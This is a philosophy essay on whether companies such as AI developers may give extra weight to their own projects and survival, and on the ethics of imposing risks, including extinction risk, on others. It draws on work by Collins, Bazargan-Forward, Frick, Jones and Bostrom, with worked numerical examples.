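A company that defends its actions by citing its own survival assumes that it can have a prerogative, but the arguments for prerogatives all start from individual people. A company might have a prerogative of its own because it is also an agent with projects. If not, it might borrow one from the people it acts for.

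### How a company makes up its mind

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents, distinct from their members. Philosophers call these organisations group agents. *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (Collins and Lawford-Smith 2015) adopts their account, on which an agent needs something that plays the role of desires, something that plays the role of beliefs about its surroundings, and a way of getting from these to decisions. A firm can have all of this without having a mind like ours. Its members supply information and opinions, its procedures turn these into a decision, and the members carry it out in their jobs.

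A group's decision can differ from what any of its members would have chosen, which is a reason to attribute it to the group rather than to the members. Suppose that the three directors of an AI company agree to release a new model only if it is safe enough, customers want it and a rival is about to release something similar. Each director rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the release. But if the board votes on the claims separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the company releases a model that no director would have released. Stephanie Collins's *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020) gives the example of a gallery whose curators all dislike contemporary art but want to replace it with different things, so the gallery goes on showing it as a compromise.

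A group agent can also have moral duties. As Collins and Lawford-Smith point out, people can recognise moral reasons that apply to other agents, so they can design a procedure that takes in the moral reasons that apply to their organisation and acts on them. This is enough for us to hold the organisation to its promises or blame it for the harm it does. It doesn't settle whether the organisation may also favour itself, because an agent can be able to do its duty without having anything that would justify its doing less than the best.

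### The gallery and the gas station

Peter Singer thinks that well-off individuals should give a great deal to the global poor, but he does not think that art galleries should. In a passage Collins and Lawford-Smith quote, he says that galleries "were set up for a different purpose" and that giving their funds to the poor would probably breach their founding deeds. Donors who gave money for pictures might sue.

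Collins adds the example of a small family-owned gas station. Selling sustainable energy would be better for the climate, but the station's margins are slim, moving into a new industry is expensive, and the attempt might put it out of business. Most people would say that this is too much to ask. They would also say that another station would soon take its place, and that regulators, voters and consumers are the ones who ought to change the industry. These last two points are impartial arguments, like a developer's claim that a more careless firm would take its place, so they don't show that the station has a prerogative.

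Singer's remark about founding deeds concerns what the gallery owes its donors, so it is not quite an appeal to a prerogative either. A gallery that has promised to spend a gift on pictures would have a reason to do so even if nobody were ever allowed to favour their own projects.

Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that groups and individuals have the same kinds of duty, including duties to keep promises, help people in need and make up for past wrongs, and that these duties are equally strong for both. The duty not to cause harm is one of the easiest to extend to groups, because it is justified by the victims' rights or by the general good, and neither depends on who causes the harm. If so, a developer that injures people cannot expect to be treated more leniently for being a company.

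They consider two reasons for thinking that groups and individuals differ in how demanding their moral duties can be. Organisations exist to pursue particular ends, so it may seem excessive to ask an oil company to stop looking for oil or a church to put the climate before worship. This suggests asking less of groups. But an oil company that has to give up oil does not feel despair or loss, which suggests asking more.

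They reply that neither feature is exclusive to groups or to individuals. Someone who has built her life around teaching or raising children has ends as central to her as oil is to the company, and many philosophers think morality may not override those ends, at least if they are otherwise permissible. As for feeling, some people lack the usual emotional responses, and groups have members who would grieve if their football club or church abandoned its aims.

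The point about central ends is fair, but the one about feeling does very little to support an organisation's claim to a prerogative. If a football club gives up football, the supporters feel the loss, but the club does not. Their grief may be a good reason to keep the club going, but that reason is about the supporters, just as it would be if they loved a building or a stretch of coast.

Even if the parity argument succeeds, a company gets no more latitude than the pianist, and its decisions usually affect far more people than hers.

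### Costs to members

Five years after the parity paper, Collins concluded, much less generously, that no moral duty is ever too demanding on a group as such. She considers and rejects two ways a duty might be.

One view is that a duty is too demanding on a group whenever it is too demanding on at least some of its members. A natural defence of the gas station takes this view and points to the family whose savings are in it. Collins replies with the example of an organisation whose only goal is justice. Its campaigns might take up its members' evenings and weekends and leave them exhausted, but the organisation is getting exactly what it wants. The members may have a strong complaint, which may even release the organisation from its duty, but the burden still falls on them rather than on the organisation. Similarly, if keeping my promise to a friend would cause you great suffering, I may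 no longer have to keep it, but that doesn't make the promise demanding on me.

A group can also lose something without its members suffering. Suppose Sweden wants to preserve a sense of political community, and giving foreigners the vote would weaken it. Even if every Swede had stopped caring about this, the reform would still frustrate one of Sweden's aims.

One might object that members are not outsiders to their own organisation. They do its work, so when it asks too much of them, they impose the burden on themselves. Collins answers that a group member's life has separate parts. The part that does the group's work shares the group's goals, whereas the part that wants an evening off is outside the group. This is a strange way to describe an employee, but the conclusion doesn't need it. It is enough that the employee and the company are different agents with different aims.

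Whether a developer may carry on can depend on whether its staff's losses count as its own. Suppose that slowing down would reduce the staff's well-being by 100 units in total and spare outsiders a loss of 300. If the staff's losses were the company's own, a multiplier of 5 would raise them to 500, and the company could carry on. If the staff are other people whose interests the company affects, their losses stay at 100 and it must slow down. The company should take its employees' livelihoods into account, but it cannot give their losses the extra weight it gives its own.

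Brian Berkey had already argued in 2019 that members' complaints cannot be added up into a complaint on the group's behalf. According to Collins, Berkey reasoned that a group is not a subject of experience, so nobody undergoes the total. He also thought that individual complaints would never be in proportion to the good that a large organisation can do. Collins notes that this second argument assumes a controversial view, since some philosophers believe there is a fixed limit on what morality may ask of a person, however much good is at stake.

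### Deep preferences

The other proposal that Collins rejects is that a duty is too demanding of a group if it frustrates a deep preference that is otherwise morally acceptable. She calls a group's preference deep if the group has held it for a long time, bases many other preferences on it and ranks it among the most important. A gallery's preference for displaying art would qualify, and so might a developer's for building advanced AI. Collins tests the proposal by asking whether three defences of individual people's projects would also protect a group's projects.

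Garrett Cullity's defence is based on our duties to help one another. If I could easily put you in touch with a long-lost friend, I ought to do it. That duty would make little sense if you were not permitted to look for him yourself, and if you may pursue a project like that, so may I. Collins thinks the argument fails for groups because we do not believe one company has to help another achieve its ambitions. The law may require technology firms to share code, but such rules are meant to benefit the public. An employer may have to give its staff parental leave, but that cannot show that the employer may pursue similar projects, since a company cannot have children.

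Liam Murphy argues that it is unfair to ask some people to make large sacrifices because others are doing nothing, since nobody would have to give up very much if everybody did their share of good. A developer asked to slow down while its rivals carry on might say something similar. Collins doubts that groups are owed fair treatment for their own sake, as people are, but she allows that it might be wrong to hold one university to higher standards than another. Even so, equal treatment might not protect any group's projects, because the fair way to treat oil companies may be to require all of them to change their business. Likewise, a developer's complaint about having to slow down alone is a reason to make its rivals slow down too, but not much of a reason to let the industry continue at full speed.

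The remaining defence, from Williams and Scheffler, rests on a person's deepest commitments and on the independence of the personal point of view. Several philosophers say that this cannot apply to organisations because they are not conscious. Collins sets that objection aside, since neither Williams nor Scheffler says much about feelings, and argues instead that groups acquire their projects in the wrong way. When founders set up a company, they impose a decision procedure on it from outside, and its convictions come from that procedure. Parents influence their children but cannot install a procedure that settles what they will care about. People therefore have fuller agency over their projects than groups do, so we have less reason to protect groups' projects.

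She considers the worry that an agent with such incomplete agency could not have duties at all. She replies that having duties requires only the ability to make decisions that respond to them. We can address demands and advice to a company, and it can take them into account, whoever designed its procedures.

This seems the weakest part of her case. In the earlier paper, she and Lawford-Smith argued that people choose their central ends less freely than we like to think, and that organisations can change theirs, as when a firm moves into a new line of business. Collins also points out later in the 2020 paper that nearly all groups have rules for changing their own rules. If a company has rewritten its procedures several times since its founders left, they seem to be about as much its own as a strict religion is for someone who was brought up in it, thought it over and decided to stay. If organisations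 lack prerogatives, it is more likely because of what they stand to lose than because of how they began.

### What a group cannot do

Collins does not think organisations have to do whatever would be best. A duty may lapse because it would burden other people too much, including the members in their private lives, or because the group is unable to perform it. She gives the example of friends who form a basketball team and decide everything by talking until they agree. They could turn the team into a knitting circle, but only after talking it through, so the team cannot have a duty to produce blankets by this afternoon. In a large organisation, a comparable change might take months or years.

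She thinks this explains why the demands on the gallery and the gas station seemed excessive. We notice that they cannot change overnight and wrongly conclude that they need not change at all. A racist who cannot get rid of his prejudices this week must still work on them. Similarly, if a group can do something now that would enable it to do the right thing later, and the right thing will still be worth doing by then, it has a duty to begin.

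Collins's main example is ExxonMobil, which might be unable to abandon oil if its fundamental purpose were selling it. But she thinks its purpose may be better described as supplying energy, and she cites its ventures into biofuels, wind and solar power as evidence that it was able to change all along. Similarly, a developer that says it exists to build the most capable AI systems may be unable to become a different kind of organisation by next month, but it could postpone a release or move staff to safety testing under its existing rules.

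Inability is also a risky excuse for a company, because proving that it cannot do better gives everyone else a reason to make the decision for it. Collins thinks that when an organisation cannot stop doing harm, the duty to stop it passes to others who can, such as governments or the organisation's own members acting outside their official roles. They may have to change its constitution from outside or, in an extreme case, shut it down. Inability therefore doesn't protect a company in the way a prerogative protects a person, who may refuse a sacrifice and carry on with her life.

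### What Standard Oil had to lose

If nothing can be good or bad for an organisation itself, as opposed to the people connected with it, then the organisation has no losses of its own to multiply.

Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group agents and moral status*, hold that organisations have no welfare in the morally important sense. They set out to explain why we seem to owe organisations some things but not others. If you break a contract with the University of Oxford, you seem to wrong the university, and someone who grew up in a good orphanage seems to owe it gratitude. But nobody thinks that Goldman Sachs should have a vote, or that breaking up Standard Oil, the American oil monopoly, was like killing a person.

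Their explanation is that, strictly, we owe organisations nothing. A claim arises only when something would make somebody's life better or worse, and organisations do not have lives of that kind because they are not conscious. (List's *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018) also argues, tentatively, that group agents lack consciousness.) But people have an interest in doing things well together and in taking part in something larger and more complicated than anyone could manage alone. Breaking your promise to Oxford spoils what its members are doing together, so your duty to keep the promise is a duty to them.

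John D. Rockefeller, who built Standard Oil, may have had an interest in keeping it in one piece, since it was what Lovett and Riedener call his "grand project". They think others had weightier interests in breaking it up. Its competitors did not want to be forced out of business by underhand methods, and its customers did not want to pay inflated prices. These interests justified dissolving the company, though they would not have justified killing Rockefeller.

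Lovett and Riedener's paper is about what we owe to organisations, not what organisations may do for themselves. But if they are right, a developer that fails loses nothing beyond what its founders, staff and investors lose.

Takahashi (2026) gives the most direct reply, in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*. Many philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, or that it contains goods such as achievement and knowledge. Organisations have desires on the same functional account that makes them agents, and they can certainly achieve things. Most theories of well-being therefore seem to allow that things can go well or badly for an organisation. We also talk as though they can. If a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason, everyone connected with it may be better off, but we might still say the decision was bad for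 the company.

Takahashi also argues that well-being does not require consciousness in the way people usually suppose. In one example, a man called Ian lives for 75 years but spends 60 of them in a vegetative state, with no capacity for consciousness. We can still say that his life as a whole was unfortunate for him. Takahashi proposes a weaker condition: a thing can have well-being only if it is capable of consciousness or has a part that has well-being. A company, unlike a chair, meets this condition because it has people in it.

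The example of Ian does little to show that organisations have well-being, since he was conscious for fifteen years and a company is never conscious. Satisfying the weaker condition also shows little, because an ecosystem with animals in it would satisfy it too. Takahashi replies that satisfying it isn't enough to show that something has well-being. The argument from theories of well-being is better, but someone who finds it absurd that a firm's life could go well for the firm may take the argument as an objection to those theories.

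If Takahashi is right, organisations probably have self-interested reasons, so a defender of corporate prerogatives would have something to give extra weight to. It is unclear how much these reasons matter to begin with. Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status, and a company's failure to double its revenue as planned seems to matter less than a person's failure to achieve a lifelong ambition. In any case, a self-interested reason to do something does not by itself make it permissible to do it at other people's expense, since a thief also has self-interested reasons to steal.

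### The hired rescuer

If the losses that matter belong to people, perhaps the company can act on those people's prerogatives. Saba Bazargan-Forward defends a similar idea in *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy* (2018). Suppose a woman and two strangers are drowning. If she could save either herself or both strangers, her prerogative would allow her to save herself. But she cannot reach safety on her own, and somebody else has to choose whom to save. A passer-by with no connection to any of them ought, other things equal, to save the two strangers. Bazargan-Forward thinks the woman can extend her permission to a representative, or "vest" it in them, so that a rescuer she has hired, for example, may save her instead of the strangers.

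The idea is plausible once we separate the person who acts from the person who would bear the loss. The rescuer steers the boat, but the woman's own status as someone with a life to lead allows her life to count for more. Requiring the rescuer to go to the strangers would in effect require the woman to die for them. If she is not required to do this when she can swim to the boat, it would be odd if she were required to merely because she needs somebody to pull her aboard.

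It also matters that the arrangement is public. If the rescuer is a lifeguard at a public beach who has secretly taken money to save one swimmer first, the private agreement does not release him from his duty to the other swimmers, who went into the water believing that he would treat them all alike. A company that presents itself as working for everyone would have a similar problem if it later defended a decision by claiming a right to put its investors first.

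Vesting covers cases where the representative withholds help. The strangers were already drowning, and the rescuer does not make their situation worse. If he threw one of them out of a lifeboat to make room for his client, he would need a different justification, because hiring him gives him only the permissions she has, and under a no-harm prerogative she may not throw anyone out for her own sake. Likewise, vesting gives a developer whose systems may injure people no more justification than its founders, staff or investors would have for injuring people themselves.

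These groups also differ in what they can lend. A founder who has given twenty years to a company has the sort of commitment that Williams had in mind, and losing the company might be as hard for him as losing music would be for the pianist. But his prerogative covers only his own loss, and as the example of Rockefeller suggests, many other people may have more at stake. Employees may also care deeply about the work, though many could do similar work elsewhere. It is also less clear that they have asked the company to represent them, since the company hired them. Investors hand over money on the understanding that the company will use it for their benefit, and directors may have legal duties to them as a result. But most investors stand to lose part of their savings, which is a fairly small loss even when multiplied by 5.

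A company might answer that it acts for thousands of people and can add their prerogatives together. Suppose a thousand employees would each lose 10 units if the company slowed down. If each loss is multiplied by 5, the total is 50,000. But each employee's prerogative lets her multiply only her own loss, so she would count 50 for herself and 9,990 for her colleagues, or 10,040 in all. If vesting lets a representative do only what the person represented could have done, the company seems to be limited to the smaller figure, which is barely more than the impartial total of 10,000.

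There is also a case for adding clients' prerogatives together. Suppose that two people are drowning in different bays, each near four drowning strangers, and that each has hired a rescuer who can save either the client or the strangers. With a multiplier of 5, each rescuer may save his client, whose life counts for five against the strangers' four. Two people live and eight die. Now put everyone in the same bay, with one rescuer who represents both clients and must choose between them and the eight strangers. If we add the clients' prerogatives, their lives count for ten and the rescuer may save them. By either client's own reckoning, their lives count for only six, five for the client's own and one for the other's, and the rescuer may not. It is hard to see why sharing a rescuer should make such a difference.

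Perhaps prerogatives do add up in such cases. If so, the citizens whom a developer puts at risk may also appoint a representative. A government acting for them could count their losses five times over as well, and they will usually outnumber the company's staff and shareholders. Adding prerogatives together might help a company explain why it was willing to carry on, but it would give the government at least as good a reason to stop it.

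Sarah Stroud's *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency* (2010) suggests another way for people to combine their permissions. Some of the projects that matter most to us are shared with others, such as bringing up a child or keeping a friendship going, and Stroud uses the idea of a shared project to explain why we may favour the people we share it with. A small team that has worked on a problem together for years might have such a project, and its members might reasonably say "it's ours" where a lone researcher would say "it's mine". If the project fails, each member loses something that mattered to her partly because the others were in it too. We should count that loss once for each member, without adding a separate loss for the team. The case also becomes weaker as the organisation grows, because someone who holds its shares through a pension fund, perhaps without knowing it,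 does not share the project in anything like the way friends share a friendship.

### Public roles

Another reason to be careful about carrying personal permissions into an organisation is that people who work there exercise powers that exist for other purposes. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter's education even when other children need the money more. If she works for the education ministry, she is still a mother, but she may not send public money to a school because her daughter goes there.

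In *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978), Nagel thinks that the morality of public office gives more weight to results than private morality does, and also requires stricter impartiality. Someone who takes on a public role accepts the institution's purposes and gives up some of the freedom to act on personal interests and attachments. Nagel worried about officials who feel free to do things in office that they would never do in private life, because so much depends on the results, but who forget that the same role limits their right to favour themselves and their friends.

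Robert Goodin draws a similar contrast in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). He argues that the features that make utilitarianism seem a cold and intrusive guide to private life are virtues in someone who makes public policy. We would think badly of a friend who treated us exactly as she treated strangers, but we expect that impartiality from a tax inspector.

Nagel and Goodin are mainly concerned with governments, but a private company can also hold the kind of power that gives us reason to expect impartiality from officials, which is power over people who cannot easily avoid it. Nobody expects a bakery to be impartial between its own success and a competitor's, but people can avoid a bakery more easily than they can avoid the effects of an AI system that their employer, bank or hospital uses, or of an accident that spreads beyond the developer's customers. To the extent that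 a developer makes decisions for people who never agreed to deal with it, it has less claim to a private person's freedom to favour their own projects and more reason to be impartial, as we expect officials to be.

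## The driver and the pedestrian: when one may put others at risk for one's own ends

A careful driver is on her way to the cinema in a well-maintained car when a part fails without warning. She loses control and kills a child playing in a front garden. Bazargan (2014; now Bazargan-Forward), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, argues that the driver is not culpable, because on the evidence she had, the risk was small enough to make driving permissible. In Bazargan's view, she still bears a little moral responsibility for the death, since she could have known that even safe driving is risky, and she took that risk for an evening out.

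The niece who kills her uncle knows that he will die, whereas the driver exposes other people only to a chance of harm. Philosophers call this risk imposition, and most of the harm that an AI developer might do is of this kind. A rule about risk imposition is hard to state. A flat ban would forbid driving, and even making toast in a block of flats, since toasters sometimes start fires, while a ban only on acts that are certain to cause harm would permit almost anything. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you are asleep. The gun does not fire and you never find out, so you are not injured, but few people would say that he has done nothing wrong.

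In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses the first half of this puzzle to defend AI development. It is acceptable to drive to work or see a friend, even though we might run somebody over or pass on the flu, so Decker argues that the risk of AI killing people cannot by itself settle whether to build it. That is true, but a theory that permits driving may still forbid a company to put everyone on Earth at risk, depending on what makes driving acceptable.

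### A right not to be put at risk

David McCarthy and several other philosophers hold that people have a right against being exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right against being harmed. This explains what is wrong with the roulette, but it also seems to imply that drivers violate the rights of everyone they pass. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two replies to this objection. One is that a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The other is that people may sometimes infringe the right if they compensate those they expose. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection seems to defeat the view unless somebody can say where the threshold lies.

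A threshold would have to apply to a series of acts as well as to each act alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for advanced AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) warns against letting a company treat such a figure as the limit for each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% by the thirty-fifth release.

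Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, keeps the right against having risks imposed on us but changes the notion of risk. We can ask how probable it is that an act will lead to harm, and also how abnormal it would be if it did. When a careful driver kills someone, people look for an explanation, such as a failed part, but a death in Russian roulette needs no such explanation. This separates the two cases well. A developer that cannot say why its systems behave as they do would find it hard to show that a disaster would be abnormal in the way the driver's accident is.

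John Oberdiek tries to explain what is bad about a risk even when nothing comes of it. He compares imposing a risk to setting traps along the paths a person might take. She may never step on one, but she has fewer safe options than before, and she needs a range of them to lead a life of her own. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* objects that Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, and that a risk in this sense does no harm. If the evidence points to a trap where there is none, the path is as safe as before.

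A risk to everyone raises a further difficulty for Oberdiek, because it makes every option more dangerous by the same amount. A young woman choosing between teaching and carpentry has the same choice as before. Oberdiek can answer that neither option is now safe, but his account seems to fit a minefield, which people can go round, better than a danger nobody can escape.

### Exchanging risks

Perhaps driving is acceptable because drivers endanger one another to about the same degree, and each puts up with the danger from the others in return for using the road. The legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory of accident law on this idea in 1972. Under his theory, two pilots who share the sky expose each other to similar risks, but a pilot whose plane falls on a house owes damages to the people inside because he exposed them to a danger that they did not pose to him.

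Reciprocity fits two drivers better than a driver and a pedestrian, because a pedestrian can do very little damage to a car. It fits AI developers even less well. Rival developers may endanger one another, but a farmer in Kenya poses no comparable risk to any of them. A developer's own staff would also die in a global catastrophe, but this does not strengthen the developer's case. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing himself and his three passengers. Nobody thinks that sharing the danger entitles him to go ahead if the passengers say no.

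Sven Ove Hansson considers the whole social practice rather than the exchange between two people. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, he holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This criterion justifies the risk to the pedestrian, who poses little danger to drivers but relies on ambulances, buses and deliveries. It may not justify the risk to someone who lives beside a motorway and gets noise from it but no benefit.

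Hansson's criterion applies to each exposed person, so a company cannot meet it by citing its own profits. It would have to show that the Kenyan farmer is better off in a world where companies take such risks with AI than in one where they do not. This test is demanding, but a developer could in principle pass it without giving its own interests any extra weight.

### What each person could accept

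Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare one person's objection to a rule with another's, and many refuse to add objections together. When a rule permits a risk, they have to decide whether to compare the objections before or after the outcome is known. After a driver kills a child, the child's objection to a rule that permits driving is far stronger than anyone's objection to staying at home, so judging by outcomes (ex post) appears to forbid driving. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which truly avoid adding up people's losses work only in "a handful of oddball cases", and that they would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky activities.

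Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges risky acts by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante). In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About a thousand children will die if the doctors choose the riskier vaccine, but it gives every child the better prospect, so none has a strong objection to it in advance. Driving is permissible for the same reason, as long as the freedom to travel is worth a small risk of death to each person.

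The method is much less attractive when some people bear the risk and others gain. Suppose a project exposes everybody in the world to a 1% chance of death, and its founder would lose 11 units by stopping. If a death is a loss of 1,000 units, as in the uncle example, each person has an expected loss of 10. The founder's individual claim is the strongest, so a rule that satisfies the strongest claim would let him endanger eight billion people. Contractualists refuse to add claims together in order to protect individuals from being sacrificed to large numbers of people with trivial complaints, but in this case the refusal protects the person who is endangering everyone else. A contractualist could block this result with a separate restriction on harming people, but then that restriction, rather than the comparison of claims, would rule out the project.

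Frick's approach also has trouble explaining compensation after an accident. Most people think the driver or her insurer owes the child's family something. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of risky practices should be compensated. If the child's good prospects were enough to justify the driving to her, it is unclear what complaint she has left when she is hit.

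Nobody can be compensated after an extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. A company could try to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, uses a typical American estimate of $10 million for the value of a life. At that rate, each person would be owed $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, and paying eight billion people would cost $800 trillion. The American figure is probably too high for most of the world if it reflects what people can afford to pay for safety, but it would be strange to conclude that poor people are owed less for being put in danger.

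### Who decides

In December 2018, people in Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and throwing rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose father said he did not want to be "their real-world mistake". Maheshwari and Nyholm think complaints like his are largely about power. The companies decided how much danger he and his family lived with, without having to ask him or answer to him. The companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules.

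Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this kind of power domination. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master may never interfere, but he could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave's freedom depends on his master's will. Similarly, even if a developer never causes a disaster, people may object that their safety depends on its choices. On this view, paying them would not be enough, because the developer could still decide for them. They need a say in the decision and a way to hold the developer accountable.

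Any driver has a little of this power over the people she passes. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination counts against driving, but that the benefits can outweigh it. Elsewhere, they say that a risk which creates a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. The two claims are hard to combine, and if benefits can justify domination on the road, a developer will say they can justify it in a laboratory. A better reply may be that drivers have much less unchecked power than it seems, because they need licences, courts can punish them, and pedestrians can vote for lower speed limits.

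The taxi driver at least asks his passengers, but Häggström recognises that a company cannot get permission from eight billion people one by one, because giving each of them a veto would stop every large project. Hansson points out that anything weaker than an individual veto leaves people unable to opt out, so it can hardly be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A majority would still be accepting a risk on behalf of people who voted against it, but the company would no longer be deciding for everyone. This also fits Seth Lazar's view that people have a say over whether their own interests count, since each of us may choose not to press our interest in being safe, but a developer may not make that choice for us.

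### Eighty million expected deaths

A prerogative with a multiplier can at least give a definite answer if we replace gains and losses with expected gains and losses. Lazar has argued that opponents of consequentialism can use much of ordinary decision theory in this way, if they adapt it to let agents favour or sacrifice their own interests.

Suppose, for illustration, that the trip to the cinema is worth a hundredth of a unit to the driver and has a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone. If a death counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss to others is a hundred-thousandth of a unit. That is a thousandth of what she gains, so she may go even if M is 1. Ordinary driving can therefore be justified without a prerogative, so it isn't evidence that people may endanger others whenever their own projects matter enough to them.

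Now take a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, again as an illustration. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. If an organisation may weigh its money against other people's lives at the same rate as the niece who keeps her $10,000 instead of saving a stranger, it may run the risk whenever stopping would cost it at least

80 million × $10,000 = $800 billion.

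The formula gives the same result. If $10,000 is one unit, then $800 billion is 80 million units, and multiplying by an M of 1,000 gives 80 billion, which is exactly the expected loss to others. A pure-cost prerogative that grows in proportion to the agent's loss would therefore let a sufficiently valuable company risk humanity's survival to protect its finances.

One mistake here is to treat money as if it were well-being. The same $10,000 may be worth one unit of well-being to a woman of ordinary means and almost nothing to a billionaire. If Lovett and Riedener are right that organisations have no well-being, the company itself loses none. Some of the money may not be lost overall, since customers may spend it with a safer firm instead.

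But suppose the whole loss does fall on people of ordinary means, say 80 million small shareholders who would each lose $10,000. Like the thousand employees in the earlier example, each may multiply only her own loss, so she counts 1,000 units for herself and one for each of the others. The total is about 80 million units, equivalent to 80,000 deaths. That would justify a risk of about one in 100,000, a thousandth of the risk the company wanted to take. Almost all of the total comes from counting the shareholders' losses impartially, and the prerogative adds the equivalent of only one death.

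Even a single person with a great deal to lose could not justify a much greater risk. If losing the company would be as bad for its founder as dying, he would lose 1,000 units. Multiplied by 1,000, that is a million units, or a thousand expected deaths. Among eight billion people, a thousand expected deaths correspond to a risk of one in eight million.

The rate of $10,000 a life also comes from cases in which someone fails to save a stranger. If the correct prerogative is the no-harm version, the rate does not carry over to a project that would kill people. (Its defenders would need to say how small a risk must be before it no longer counts as harming.)

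The calculation also assumes that an agent with 80 million times as much to lose may let 80 million times as many people die. Tim Mulgan has proposed a prerogative without this assumption, on which values, costs and reasons are not related in fixed proportion. Suppose the permitted number of deaths grows only with the square root of the agent's loss. A loss of $10,000 still justifies one death, but a loss of $800 billion justifies about 9,000, which corresponds to a risk of roughly one in 900,000. The square root is an arbitrary choice, and rejecting proportionality does not show that the permission must grow more slowly than the loss. People seem to have especially wide latitude to protect their eyesight or their limbs, so the permission may grow faster for losses that would wreck a life, but it is hard to see why it should for the last billion of a company's $800 billion.

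Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He is unwilling to forbid such a risk on that ground alone, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. But a 1% chance is not tiny, so a developer can't rely much on this disagreement to justify imposing it.

### If the people at risk stand to gain

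A developer might stop claiming extra weight for its own project and argue instead that the work benefits the people it endangers, who might become much richer or live much longer. If these gains outweigh the risk, the project passes the impartial test with M at 1, and the developer does not need a prerogative.

Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a planner who counts everyone equally should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss from an extra year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner should accept the risk. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative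 to further consumption, and the planner should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), the planner should carry on for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way would be one in three. The risk-aversion coefficient, γ, is 1 in this case, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If γ is 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner should not start in either case. Jones says that his two annual risks are "completely made up", and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is.

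In another version, humanity faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the technology. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9% if γ is 2 and 1.9% if γ is 3. Even infinite consumption raises these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because on these assumptions the benefit of consumption has a ceiling. Longer life makes a much greater difference, because extra years of life are the same kind of thing that extinction takes away, and people do not tire of them as they do of extra consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits for 10% growth rise to 29% and 26.5%.

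Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concentrates on this benefit. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities, and he compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day as things are. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400. If p is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy as long as

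(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97%. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be one third.

Since there is also the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer, Bostrom goes on to ask when a launch would be best. In his simplest timing model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

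where m₀ is the present annual death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, people should wait for a little over nine years, and starting from 20%, for about eight months. Either way, they should launch with a risk nearly twenty times as high as the 1% in the earlier illustration.

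His more elaborate models allow for discounting, better quality of life, aversion to risk and safety tests. In many of them, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is because researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study.

The people at risk have conflicting interests, which the average of 40 years obscures. By the same formula, someone with eight years left does best if the launch happens once the risk is down to 54%, while a child with 70 years left does best if it waits until the risk is 11%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. So a launch at 19% risk would expose the child to more danger than is good for her, for the benefit of others, even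 if everybody would gain compared with never having superintelligence.

Averages can also hide much worse outcomes. Bostrom notes that p could stand for the share of the population expected to die, rather than for the chance that everyone does. Then, under the simple model, it would be acceptable to kill 97 of every 100 people for certain, since the other three would gain enough years to raise the average from 40 to 42. If nobody knew who the three would be, each person's prospects would be the same as in the original case, and anyone applying Frick's approach would have to treat the two cases alike. But if everyone knew who the three would be, the other 97 would have an overwhelming objection.

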